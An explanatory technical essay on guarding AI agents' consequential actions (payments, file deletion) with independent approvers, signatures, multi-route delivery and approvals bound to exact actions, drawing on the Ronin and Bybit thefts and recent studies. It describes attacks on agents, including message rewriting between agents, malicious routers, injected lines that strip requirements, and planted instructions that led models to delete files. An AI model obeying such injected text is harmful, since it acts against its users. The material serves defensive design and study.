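Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models agree on them. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 newer models on ten benchmarks. To predict which models would fail together, they also compressed pairs of texts from different models, because two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement on wrong answers than chance and 1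 is the maximum, the pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167 and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. A company could use this method to choose a better pair of models, but even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

Adding more models is an inefficient remedy. If every pair of n approvers has a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

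n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent judges. By the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only two independent ones.

A gate can't rely on the models' confidence to filter out shared errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from two developers were confident in the wrong answers they shared, though that comparison involved only 12 questions and the overlap was not statistically significant. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recommends treating a difference in provider or prompt as a hypothesis about independence, which seems right given the other evidence.

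Most of these measurements come from exam questions, which differ from approving a payment. Comparing an account number with a record takes little knowledge or reasoning, so models should make fewer errors on it, whether shared or not. Zanolini's experiment is more relevant to that task, and it suggests that the choice of sources matters more than the choice of models.

### The Ronin bridge

The theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 shows how a high threshold can fail when the keys are under common control. Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. The bridge held cryptocurrency for users who moved money between Ronin and the Ethereum blockchain. It released a withdrawal when five of nine validators, computers that each held a signing key, had signed it.

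If each of the nine keys had an independent 2% chance of compromise, an attacker would hold five or more of them about once in 2.7 million cases. But Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself. According to *Back to Building*, Ronin's account of the attack, the attacker deceived a Sky Mavis employee with a targeted message, then used that employee's access to move through the company's systems to all four of its validators.

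The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation associated with the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked the DAO for help distributing free transactions. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later, the attacker used it to obtain the DAO's signature from inside Sky Mavis's systems.

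With five valid signatures, the attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in two transactions. Trend Micro's *Hacker Steals Over $600M in Crypto From Axie Infinity’s Ronin Network* (2022) puts the total at about $625 million. The bridge had worked as designed, so it raised no alarm. Sky Mavis had no system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, after a user reported that they could not withdraw money.

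The rule required five signatures, and a break-in at Sky Mavis should have reached only four validators. He and Yu's bound is then five divided by four, rounded up to two, so an attacker should have needed at least one more compromise elsewhere. The forgotten permission let the same break-in reach a fifth validator, which reduced the number of compromises needed to one. Only a list of active permissions would have revealed the problem, because a list of key owners would still have shown two organisations.

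Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) blamed the small number of validators and promised to add more. The company later increased the number from nine to eleven, with a long-term goal of over 100. But He and Yu prove that adding approvers without raising the threshold can't increase the number of causes an attacker needs, because every group that could approve an action before can still do so. New validators make an attack harder only if the threshold rises with them and the organisations that run them are independent.

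Sky Mavis also raised the threshold from five to eight of the nine validators. An attacker with the same five keys would then have needed three more. But the company had chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network and couldn't sign in time. If each validator is available 95% of the time, at least five of nine are available 99.997% of the time, but at least eight are available only 92.9%.

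## Protecting the channel: signed messages and delivery by several routes

Two independent endorsers can still fail together if their answers reach the gate through the same intermediary. Suppose the registry and the bank both hold the supplier's correct account number, but the company connects to both through a single gateway run by another firm. An attacker who controls the gateway can replace the number in both answers, and the gate then counts two endorsements of a number that neither the registry nor the bank endorsed.

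In this case the attacker has compromised the channel. If the registry itself sends the false number, the attacker has compromised the source. Cryptography works well against a compromised channel but does little about a compromised source.

### Where encryption stops

TLS, the standard protocol for secure web connections, encrypts a connection and lets the client check which server it has reached. It protects only one connection at a time, and many gateways end the incoming TLS connection, read the message and forward it over a new one, so they can alter it on the way.

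Many agents reach their language model through a router, an intermediary that offers several model providers at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the router holds every prompt, response and tool result in plain text, and that the agent can't tell the provider's real response from a substitute. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 28 paid and 400 free routers. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code, and 17 routers touched cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait. The paid routers came from online shops and the free ones from public communities, so these rates may not apply to established commercial gateways.

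A malicious router could change the account number in the payment request after the model has written it. The gate can catch this if it gets the endorsements directly from the registry and the bank, because neither endorses the altered number. If the endorsements also pass through the router, the attacker can alter them to match.

### What a signature establishes

A digital signature protects the message instead of the connection. The registry computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the message, and signs the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. If a gateway changes one digit of the account number, the check fails.

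*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) reports that MCP messages carry no signatures and proposes adding them. The proposal is a draft that no standards body has adopted. A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from resending an old message, such as a registry record from before the supplier changed banks, so the proposal also adds a timestamp and a nonce, a value that the sender uses only once. Both sides must also write the same data as the same bytes, or the signature check will fail. In Sharif's example, JavaScript writes the number 1.0 as "1" and Python writes it as "1.0". The proposal therefore prescribes a single canonical form.

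An agent's own software can sign records too. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that executes tool calls signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, and digests of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. But if the registry returns a false account number, the program still issues a valid receipt for that response.

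*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the same limit for signed agent outputs. A signature establishes an output's integrity and origin, but not that its content is safe. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) tested how much this matters using 712 false messages between agents, such as a claim that a person had approved a refund. The plain form of A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712. Models of six deployed protocols, most of which use signatures, accepted between 504 and 712.

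PCM, Ghosh's own protocol, accepted only 10. It treats a claim as proven only if a party other than the sending agent recorded the event in a log that the agent can't write to. This helps when the agent is lying, but PCM assumes that the parties writing the records are honest. A log entry could show that the agent queried the registry even if the registry's answer was false.

### MIRROR: one message over several routes

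Signatures require somebody to issue, store and replace keys. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for groups of agents without keys to defend against the Agent-in-the-Middle attack. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) describes this attack, in which an attacker rewrites messages between agents without compromising the agents themselves.

MIRROR sends one message over several routes, which can be different gateways, brokers or network paths:

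1. The sender finishes the message, converts it to a canonical form and computes its digest with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 32 bytes.
2. It uses k = 2t + 1 routes. On t + 1 of them it sends the full message and the digest, and on the other t only the digest, which saves bandwidth.
3. The receiver waits for a limited time and counts the digests. A digest wins if more than half of all k routes report it. Silent routes still count towards k, so an attacker can't lower the bar by blocking them.
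4. The receiver takes the message from a full route whose content matches the winning digest. If no digest wins, it rejects the message.

The digest involves no secret, so an attacker who alters a message can recompute its digest to match. MIRROR's security depends on a majority of routes being honest, under the same 2f + 1 bound that applies to endorsers.

With t = 1, there are three routes. Routes A and B carry the registry's full response, and route C carries only its digest. In the table, D is the digest of the response with the correct account number, and D′ is the digest of a response with the attacker's number.

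| Situation | Route A | Route B | Route C | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker alters A | D′ | D | D | Accepts the correct number from B |
| Attacker alters A, and B fails by accident | D′ | Nothing | D | Rejects the message |
| Attacker alters A and C | D′ | D | D′ | Accepts the false number from A |
| Registry sends the false number | D′ | D′ | D′ | Accepts the false number |

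In the last row, every route works correctly. The compromised registry sends its false number three times, the digests match, and MIRROR delivers the number unchanged. Lun and colleagues state that the method assumes honest senders and receivers. A gate that uses MIRROR must therefore count the registry as one endorser, however many routes carried its answer.

The researchers tested MIRROR with five routes in AutoGen and CAMEL, two toolkits for building groups of agents. The agents answered multiple-choice questions and wrote code, while the attacker rewrote their messages to shift an answer or insert a malicious function. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on every programming task in AutoGen and on roughly a third of them in CAMEL. With MIRROR, it never succeeded when the attacker controlled a minority of the routes. On one set of programming tasks, the attack always failed with one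 or two compromised routes and always succeeded with three or more.

The researchers also tried using a language model to judge each message. It stopped nearly all the attacks, but in one setting it blocked 44.2% of harmless outputs. In a test with a third toolkit, MetaGPT, the judge used 35 times as many tokens as an undefended system, while MIRROR used no extra tokens.

The jump from 0% to 100% follows from the majority rule, as Lun and colleagues acknowledge, so it mainly shows that they implemented the rule correctly. Because all five routes led to one shared backend, the experiments didn't test whether real routes fail separately. A company would have to ensure that no single provider carries a majority of its routes. For example, five routes split two, two and one among three providers can survive the compromise of any one provider. The researchers also didn't measure the delay added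 by waiting for several routes.

Where keys are available, Lun and colleagues recommend signatures, which expose tampering even on a single route. The principals in a two-principal rule already hold credentials, so they can usually sign. Several routes are still useful for delivery, because a signature lets the recipient detect an altered message but not recover the original. If the registry signs its response and sends it by three routes, one honest route is enough to deliver it intact.

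### Requirements that go missing before signing

A signature also can't restore what the sender left out. Suppose a manager asks for the €18,000 payment to be made only if finance has confirmed the account. One agent reads the request and writes instructions for the others. If it omits the condition and signs the rest, every later agent receives a valid signature on an incomplete instruction.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, measured how often this happens. Their tasks covered areas such as IT access and finance approval, and each request mixed two mandatory requirements with preferences and background text. The first agent listed the requirements, quoting each verbatim and adding a rule that a program could check. Two more agents proposed settings, and a fourth made the final decision. The program checked the decision against the list, allowed one attempt at repair,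 and refused to act if a violation remained.

The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke an original requirement. In the transit attack, an intermediary changed the list. In the attack before signing, one added line in the request told the first agent to drop or rewrite a requirement.

| Model | List of requirements | No attack | Altered in transit | Attacked before signing |
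|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Unsigned | 14.6% | 79.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Signed | 14.6% | 0% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Unsigned | 11.1% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Signed | 11.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | Unsigned | 16.7% | 91.7% | 100% |
| gemma-4-12b | Signed | 16.7% | 0% | 97.2% |

Signing stopped every alteration in transit by making the system refuse. None of the three models completed a task under that attack, so an intermediary can still stop the work even if it can't forge a signature.

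The signature gave no protection against the attack before signing. Every broken requirement in the signed runs traced back to a list that was already wrong when the program signed it. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between 80.6% and 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b to variation in the later agents' replies. It isn't a benefit of signing, because both versions used identical lists.

Requirements also went missing without an attacker, because the first agent misread or overlooked them. With a signed list, the system using Qwen3-8B broke requirements in 14.6% of runs, whether or not another model shortened the text on the way. The rate fell to zero when the researchers supplied a correct list. With free-text instructions, the system broke requirements in 62.5% of runs, and in 75% when another model shortened the text.

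Chen and colleagues then tested a program that looks for sentences in the request with words such as "must" or "only" and refuses to sign a list that doesn't cover them. The program blocked every harmful decision caused by the added line, but it also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of ordinary requests, depending on the model. The researchers had taken some of its word lists from the attacks, so an attacker who chose other words might get past it. All three models are small, and larger ones may extract requirements more reliably.

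### An honest tool that signs an attacker's text

A tool can correctly sign a complete record and still pass on an attacker's instruction. If an outsider has planted an instruction in the registry's comments field, the registry signs it with the rest of the record. The signature shows that the record came from the registry, but not that an outsider wrote the comment.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested signed records with file deletion. The October 2026 correction, which replaces several headline results from the August version, describes 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 of them, the record was unsigned, expired, already used, altered or signed with the wrong key, and the checking program rejected every one before the model saw it. These checks follow fixed rules, so the result shows that the program works as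 designed.

In other trials, an honest tool had signed a record containing an attacker's request to delete files. A gate allowed deletions only with a token, a permission limited to one directory. Without a token, the models tried to delete files in 105 of 150 trials, and the gate blocked every attempt. With a token, the gate blocked all 83 attempts to delete files outside the permitted directory. But when the attacker named a target inside the directory, the files were deleted in 31 of 42 trials. The signature and the token were both valid, but neither could show whether the user wanted the deletion.

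Leong notes that signatures on individual records also can't reveal that a record is missing. An attacker on the channel could hold back a notice that the supplier has closed an account. Numbering the messages would let the receiver detect the gap.

### Comparing fields instead of wording

Since a signature can't show that the registry's number is correct, the gate has to check it against a second source. MIRROR's method of comparing digests doesn't work for this, because it needs identical bytes. The registry might return a record with the account number in groups of four digits, while the bank might return a sentence with the same number without spaces. The two digests would differ even though the sources agree.

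A language model could judge whether the two answers mean the same thing, but text in either answer could then influence the verdict. An ordinary program can instead compare typed fields, which have an agreed meaning and format. For the supplier payment, the gate could work like this:

1. Ask both sources about the same company registration number.
2. Require each answer to contain the registration number, the account number and a date in separate fields.
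3. Remove spaces from the account numbers and put any letters in capitals.
4. Count two endorsements only if both the registration numbers and the account numbers match exactly.
5. Treat a missing or unreadable field as no endorsement.

The registration number ties the account to the supplier. If the bank confirmed only that an account exists, it would confirm the attacker's account too. Company names are less suitable because one source may write "Müller" and the other "Mueller". The program ignores the comments field, so an instruction there can't affect the comparison.

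Even typed fields need strict formats. Ghosh found that one common function reads the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1, while macOS reads it as 127.0.0.1. PCM therefore accepts only forms that every checking program reads the same way and treats the rest as unproven. It also writes money in whole cents. Many programs store numbers in a format that is exact only to about 16 digits, so two 18-digit account numbers that differ only in the last digit can compare as equal. Storing account numbers as text avoids this and keeps any leading zeros.

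Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for using a program rather than a model. They gave the program and a language model the same information about 61 decisions in which Qwen3-8B's system broke a requirement under attack. The program flagged 78.7% of the decisions and the language model flagged 59.0%. The other two models' systems made too few such decisions for a useful comparison.

Some sources provide only prose, such as a letter from the bank, so a model has to extract details like the account number. Chen and colleagues suggest extracting them twice and comparing the results. This can catch a misreading, but if the letter is forged, both extractions will return the attacker's number.

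The date field guards against old answers. In Ghosh's test, all 10 false messages that PCM accepted cited a real event that a later one had undone, such as a software test that passed before somebody changed the code. A bank's confirmation can also become outdated if the supplier closes the account, so the gate should set an age limit for confirmations and request a new one from the bank once that limit has passed.

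## Tying an approval to one exact action

Suppose the registry and the bank give the same account number for the supplier, and a member of the finance staff approves the €18,000 payment. If the software running the agent records only that this run has approval, an attacker who controls the agent can then replace the account number, and the payment will still go through as approved. More approvers wouldn't help, because the attacker makes the change after all of them have agreed.

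An attacker can also replay the approval, so that the company pays €18,000 twice, or use a standing permission for an action it doesn't cover. For example, if a user lets the agent send status emails to one customer without asking, the attacker might get it to send one to a stranger. In each case somebody did approve something, so the gate has to check what they approved and whether anyone has already used the approval.

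### Dynamic linking in European payment rules

Banks faced this problem before AI agents existed. If a one-time code shows only that the customer is present, a thief who obtains the code can use it for a different transfer. The European Union addressed this in a 2018 regulation. According to its recitals (EUR-Lex, 2018), remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud, so authentication should "dynamically link" each transaction to an amount and a payee that the payer specified.

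The chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and requires the code to be specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the list of payees, so it alone wouldn't reveal a change in how the total is divided among them.

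An approval for an agent's action has to cover every argument. An amount and a payee describe a simple transfer well enough, but an email has recipients, a subject, a body and attachments, and any of them could be harmful.

### When an approval counts as a second factor

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) starts from two-factor login. A person who types a password and a one-time code into the same phishing page has given the phisher both, so the two amount to one factor against that attacker. The paper applies the same reasoning to agents. An approval protects an action only if an attacker who has compromised the agent can't produce that approval, and only if the approval commits to exactly the action that the system executes.

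The agent's reach includes its memory, its tools, the machine it runs on, any credentials stored there and every chat it can write to. A "reply yes to continue" prompt in the agent's chat fails the test, because anyone who can write in that chat can answer. A passkey (a private key that a device uses to sign logins) also fails if it is on the agent's machine, but would pass if it were on the user's phone. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which two agents rightly distrusted an email but then asked the owner to confirm it through an account that the attacker might have controlled.

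They break the criterion down into seven properties:

- Agent independence: nothing within the agent's reach can produce, read or reuse the approval.
- Effect binding: the action that runs has the same digest as the action the user signed.
- Single use: an approval expires, and it can cause at most one execution.
- Trusted rendering: trusted code writes what the approver sees, and different actions look different.
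- Non-repudiation: anyone with the user's public key can check that the user's device signed this action.
- Scope integrity: a standing permission covers only actions that match every approved argument, except for fields the user left open within a limit.
- Flood resistance: the agent can't get its way by sending requests until somebody gives in.

### Agent Step-Up, step by step

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) so that they had a specific design to attack and prove things about. They don't claim to have originated the idea of tying an approval to one exact action. In *SUDP* (2026), an earlier protocol, a custodian holds the credentials and performs the one operation the user has signed for, so the agent never receives a credential it could reuse.

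For the supplier payment, ASU would work like this:

1. The agent asks the gateway, which runs on a separate machine, to pay €18,000 to a certain account. It may attach an explanation.
2. The gateway turns the request into a canonical description that contains the tool, every argument with its type, every recipient or account, the user, the session and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation.
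3. It computes the SHA-256 digest of this description.
4. It checks its policy, which may allow the action, refuse it or require approval. If approval is required, the gateway stores the description and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The user opens a page on their phone that shows the stored action. The phone's passkey signs a challenge computed from the digest.
6. The gateway checks the signature against the user's public key and keeps it as a receipt.
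7. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both spend it, and executes the description it stored. If the agent sends different arguments this time, the gateway refuses.

The challenge in step 5 is

c = H(tag, h, id, n, g)

where H is SHA-256, the tag identifies the protocol version, h is the digest of the action, id is the reference number, n is a nonce and g is the digest of any standing permission. The gateway puts these in named fields and doesn't simply join them end to end. If it joined them, the reference number 12 followed by the nonce 3 would give the same text as 1 followed by 23, and one signature could pass for two different approvals.

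The canonical description also has to identify the real target, because a file path can contain a link that an attacker could redirect after the user has approved the path. When the gateway itself carries out the action, ASU resolves such links before computing the digest. The gateway adds little delay. It answers a request in about 3.5 milliseconds and verifies a signature in about 3.4, not counting the network or the time the user takes to decide.

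Like any signature, the approval doesn't show that the account number is correct, so the user still has to check it against a source other than the registry. ASU adds to the two-principal rule by preventing anyone from changing the number between the check and the payment.

### Standing permissions

Approving every action separately is tiring, so ASU lets a user tick "allow similar" when approving one. The gateway, rather than the agent, writes the resulting permission, and the permission's digest goes into the challenge that the passkey signs. The user can let the amount vary up to a cap and free text vary up to a certain length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. Each permission applies to one tool in one session, expires, and limits both the number of uses and the total amount.

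An attacker might instead split a large payment into pieces that are each too small to need approval. ASU's default policy therefore counts a user's actions together, excluding reads. After five actions or $200 within ten minutes, it requires a new approval, even for actions covered by a standing permission.

### Approvals from two people

ASU requires one person's approval, whereas the two-principal rule requires two people to approve the same action on the same occasion. Signatures on the same digest don't guarantee that the occasion was the same. Suppose the agent requests the payment at 10:00, and the clerk approves but the manager refuses. The agent requests an identical payment at 10:05, and the manager approves but the clerk, now suspicious, refuses. Neither request got two approvals, but an attacker could combine the clerk's approval from 10:00 with the manager's from 10:05.

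*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format that ties each approval to one exact action. It is a company's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and is still a work in progress. Every approver signs the digest of the action together with a random value issued for that attempt. The system that relies on the approvals, or a component it trusts, must issue this value. If the software that collects the signatures could choose the value, it could reuse an old one and mix approvals from different attempts. The party that requests an action can never be one of its approvers.

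The draft also covers the list that links approvers' names to their keys. Whoever controls this list can register their own key under the manager's name and then sign as the manager. The company itself therefore has to sign the list, and if the approval service runs the list, a second party has to vouch for each new entry.

Ensuring that an approval is used only once requires a shared record of used approvals. If two payment systems keep separate records, each could accept the same approval once. Schrock's draft guarantees single use only among systems that share one record.

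### What the proofs establish

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with Tamarin, a program that analyses a model of a protocol for any number of simultaneous sessions and returns an attack if a property fails. In the model, the agent is the attacker, and it chooses every call and sees every signature and every reply from the gateway. The researchers tested 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs, and each was true or false as they had predicted.

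For ASU, Tamarin proved that an action is executed under an approval only if the user approved that action beforehand, and that each approval causes at most one execution. An action under a standing permission uses the approved tool and recipient and doesn't exceed the approved amount. A third party who holds only the user's public key accepts a receipt only if the user's device signed exactly that action.

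Single use holds without further assumptions. Each of the other results depends on at least one of three assumptions, and when the researchers removed an assumption from the model, Tamarin found an attack.

| Hypothesis | Attack that returns without it |
|---|---|
| The user decides from the gateway's description, not from the agent's explanation | The agent describes a payment of 500 to the attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice, and the user approves it |
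| Only the holder of the device can register a user's first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey for a user who has none, then approves its own requests |
| The approval page shows the same action that it asks the passkey to sign | The page shows one action and gets a signature for another |

The last hypothesis is necessary because a passkey doesn't display what it signs. If that hypothesis fails, the receipt still correctly identifies what the device signed, but no longer shows that the user saw it. A company can largely secure passkey registration through its procedures, and ASU requires a one-time code delivered outside the agent's reach. A proof can't establish whether users ignore the agent's explanation, because that depends on how people behave.

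The weaker designs show that the properties are separate. An approval for a whole run passed the single-use test but failed effect binding, so an attacker could use it only once, but for any action. When the researchers replaced the passkey with a key shared between user and gateway, only non-repudiation failed, because the gateway could have made the receipt itself.

The model leaves out expiry times and the free text that a standing permission allows, and a proof about the model doesn't rule out mistakes in the gateway's 5,600 lines of code. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for agent permissions, includes a similar theorem that every protected call uses up a previously unused permit matching its exact operation and arguments. Its permits also record which stored value each argument came from, so if the agent obtains the same account number again as a new value, it needs a new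 permit.

### The measured effect of binding

To measure what binding contributes, Kodathala and colleagues tested nine versions of one gateway that differed in which protections they omitted. A script played a fully compromised agent, and a program that sometimes overlooked details played the user. They counted an attack as successful only if it appeared in a mock ledger of executed actions. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after the simulated user had approved something.

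| Attack | Unbound approval | Other bound designs | ASU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments swapped after approval | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Used approval replayed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| File link redirected after approval | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Permission stretched to a new recipient | 100% | 20% | 0% |

One-time codes also failed every time against swapped arguments and redirected links, because a code doesn't identify the call it unlocks. These results follow from the designs, as the researchers acknowledge, so they mainly confirm that the gateway works as intended. They still justify requiring binding, because binding removes these attacks entirely and doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

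The 20% figure is less reliable because it depends on an assumption that the simulated user would overlook a changed recipient one time in five. The other bound designs had no standing permissions, so the email to a new recipient arrived as an ordinary request. Standing permissions can also make attacks more likely to succeed. With a simulated user who approved 30% of requests without reading them, the attack succeeded 30% of the time without standing permissions and 70% with them, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

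Binding an approval to one exact action has no effect on actions that don't need approval. An attack that split $500 into ten payments of $50 always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when it had one.

### Ten agent runtimes

Most developers use a runtime's approval step instead of writing their own. A runtime is a software library that runs the model, calls the tools and can pause until somebody approves. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They tested nine with a stand-in for the model and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Two runtimes have two approval mechanisms each, and not every test applies to every mechanism, so the total number of mechanisms varies by test.

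| Test | Mechanisms measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The approval stays tied to the approved arguments | 8 | 3 passed, 1 passed in part, 4 failed |
| A used approval stays used after a rollback | 7 | 2 passed, 5 failed |
| The runtime limits a flood of requests | 7 | None passed |

Judging by the runtimes' interfaces, the researchers also concluded that none of the ten produces a signed record that an outsider could verify.

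The binding failures all occur because the runtime takes the arguments from somewhere other than the approval. LangGraph and Agno execute the arguments in the saved state when somebody resumes the run, so anyone who can edit that state can change them. Adithyan Arun Kumar had reported this problem in Agno up to version 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested. OpenAI's Agents SDK, by contrast, ties the approval to one set of arguments and rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ.

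A runtime saves its state, including any approvals, so that it can recover from a crash. Rolling back to a copy saved before an approval was used restores that approval, and the action runs a second time. The two mechanisms that passed require a new approval for every call. Keeping a record of used approvals outside the run, as ASU's gateway does, would also prevent the repeat.

The audit covers what developers get by default, and a careful team can close several of these gaps. It doesn't cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor. The researchers wrote test procedures for those three tools but didn't run them.

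### Payment mandates and Microsoft's toolkit

Kodathala and colleagues also attacked designs that other organisations had built, including the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced for agents that shop. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user signs mandates, which record what the agent may buy and pay. A mandate for a final purchase contains a hash of the merchant-signed checkout, so it can't authorise a different checkout. If the user won't be present, they sign limits in advance in an "open" mandate, and the agent signs the final purchase within those limits.

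AP2 rejected every attempt to change a payment's amount or payee, but two weaknesses remained. Two payees can look the same on a sample approval screen, because it shows a name the merchant chose, while the mandate depends on an identifier. A spending limit across several purchases works only if the company's own software keeps a running total.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had already identified gaps in the binding itself. It used the Tamarin prover to analyse AP2 and three similar protocols, and reported 40 new inconsistencies, ten of them in AP2. AP2 provides the right checks, but a developer can leave them out. Its software kit lets a program verify a payment mandate without checking that it belongs to the final checkout. If the merchants' identifiers are blank, the kit compares names and websites instead, so it accepts a different merchant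 whose name and website match. Later stages of a real payment may catch these errors.

AP2's rule on reuse has a similar weakness, because it relies on the shopping agent, which AP2 itself treats as a potential attacker. The agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. The parties that receive mandates have to enforce single use themselves, and *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the protocol's security requirements. The paper also shows that an attacker can manipulate catalogue data or a tool's results before anyone signs, so that the signature is valid for a purchase the user never intended.

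A lost reply can also cause a duplicate payment despite single-use approvals, even without an attacker. In Jiang and colleagues' test of the Machine Payments Protocol, a server accepted a payment and then failed to deliver. A simple retry started a second payment, while a retry with the original credential didn't. If the company's bank sends the €18,000 but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may ask for approval again, and a user who believes the first attempt failed will probably give it. The supplier then gets paid twice, even though both approvals are fresh and correctly bound. To prevent this, the retry needs the same identifier as the original request so that the bank can recognise it.

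The strongest outside design in the tests was the approval module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for controlling what agents do. The module's digest covers the whole action, each approval works once, and a language model's opinion can't replace a human approval. The module doesn't limit the number of pending requests, and the researchers were able to open 50. It also writes some decimal numbers differently from the standard canonical form, so a checking program written in another programming language might reject a valid approval, though this doesn't let an attacker through.

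### Approval requests from an MCP server

MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question through the client, but the user's answer isn't tied to any action. Kodathala and colleagues had a server request approval for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. The two requests were byte-for-byte identical, and both payments went through after the user accepted.

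MCP was one of the three mechanisms that passed the audit's binding test. The server keeps the arguments, so a compromised agent can't swap them after approval. But the server also writes the approval request and carries out the action, so an attacker who controls it can request approval for a small payment and then make a large one.

Model Context Protocol (2025), the version of the specification that the researchers tested, bars servers from requesting passwords or payment credentials through such forms and sends the user to a separate web page for these. A plain "yes" to a payment isn't a credential, so the ban doesn't clearly cover it. A later revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), removed the identifier that connected a web-page request with its completion. The client now gets the outcome by repeating its original request, and a server that needs to match the web-page request to its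 completion has to add its own identifier, which a compromised server could leave out.

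## What the approver sees, and how well approvers catch attacks

Binding an approval to one exact action ensures that the company makes the payment its approvers signed, but not that they knew what they were signing. Suppose the clerk and the manager each open the approval page on their own phones, and an attacker controls the server that produces the page. The page shows them the supplier's correct account number and they both approve, but their phones sign the digest of a payment to the attacker. The gate finds valid signatures from two people on the same action and releases the €18,000.

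The attacker had to compromise only the page, because both approvers depended on it. Approvers can also be misled without a break-in if the agent writes the description they both read. Two approvers, or even ten, who read the same false description protect against this attack no better than one.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves emptied a wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion, and Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts it at $1.46 billion. Releasing money from the wallet required three signatures. *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer, describes how chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives had to approve what looked like a routine transfer between company accounts.

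All three used a web interface made by Safe, which supplies software for wallets with several signers. According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, a Safe developer had fallen for a social engineering attack earlier that month, and the attackers stole temporary keys to Safe's cloud systems from his computer. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that, according to the security firm Sygnia, the attackers then planted a modified script in Safe's cloud storage two days before the theft and replaced it with a clean one two minutes afterwards. Sygnia found the malicious script on every computer used to start or sign the transaction. Bybit said its investigators found no break-in on its own systems.

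Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, took the script apart. It left Safe's other customers alone. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the targeted wallet, it did the following:

1. It saved a copy of the intended transfer.
2. It replaced the destination and the instructions with the attackers' own.
3. It sent the altered transaction to the signer's wallet for a signature.
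4. It put the original details back beside the new signature before passing both on to the other signers.

Because of the last step, the other signers probably saw the routine transfer in their browsers too. The altered transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers, who could then take everything.

Nobody has established exactly what appeared on the signers' own devices. Rivas and colleagues show that a device able to display the request would have listed long strings of characters that people can't read. It would also have shown a 1 instead of the usual 0 in the field for the type of operation. Even a careful signer might have accepted the 1, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of that type in January. A device that couldn't display the request would have asked for a signature on data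 it didn't show.

Bybit's case differs from the Ronin theft, in which one break-in gave the attacker control of enough keys. At Bybit, three people kept their own keys, and each signature covered exactly the transaction that took effect. But the attackers wrote the only readable account of that transaction the signers had. Rivas and colleagues suggest Bybit could have used a simpler wallet whose requests a device can show in plain terms, or an internal program that checks each transaction against fixed rules. Such a program wouldn't have depended on Safe's web page.

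### What you see is what you sign

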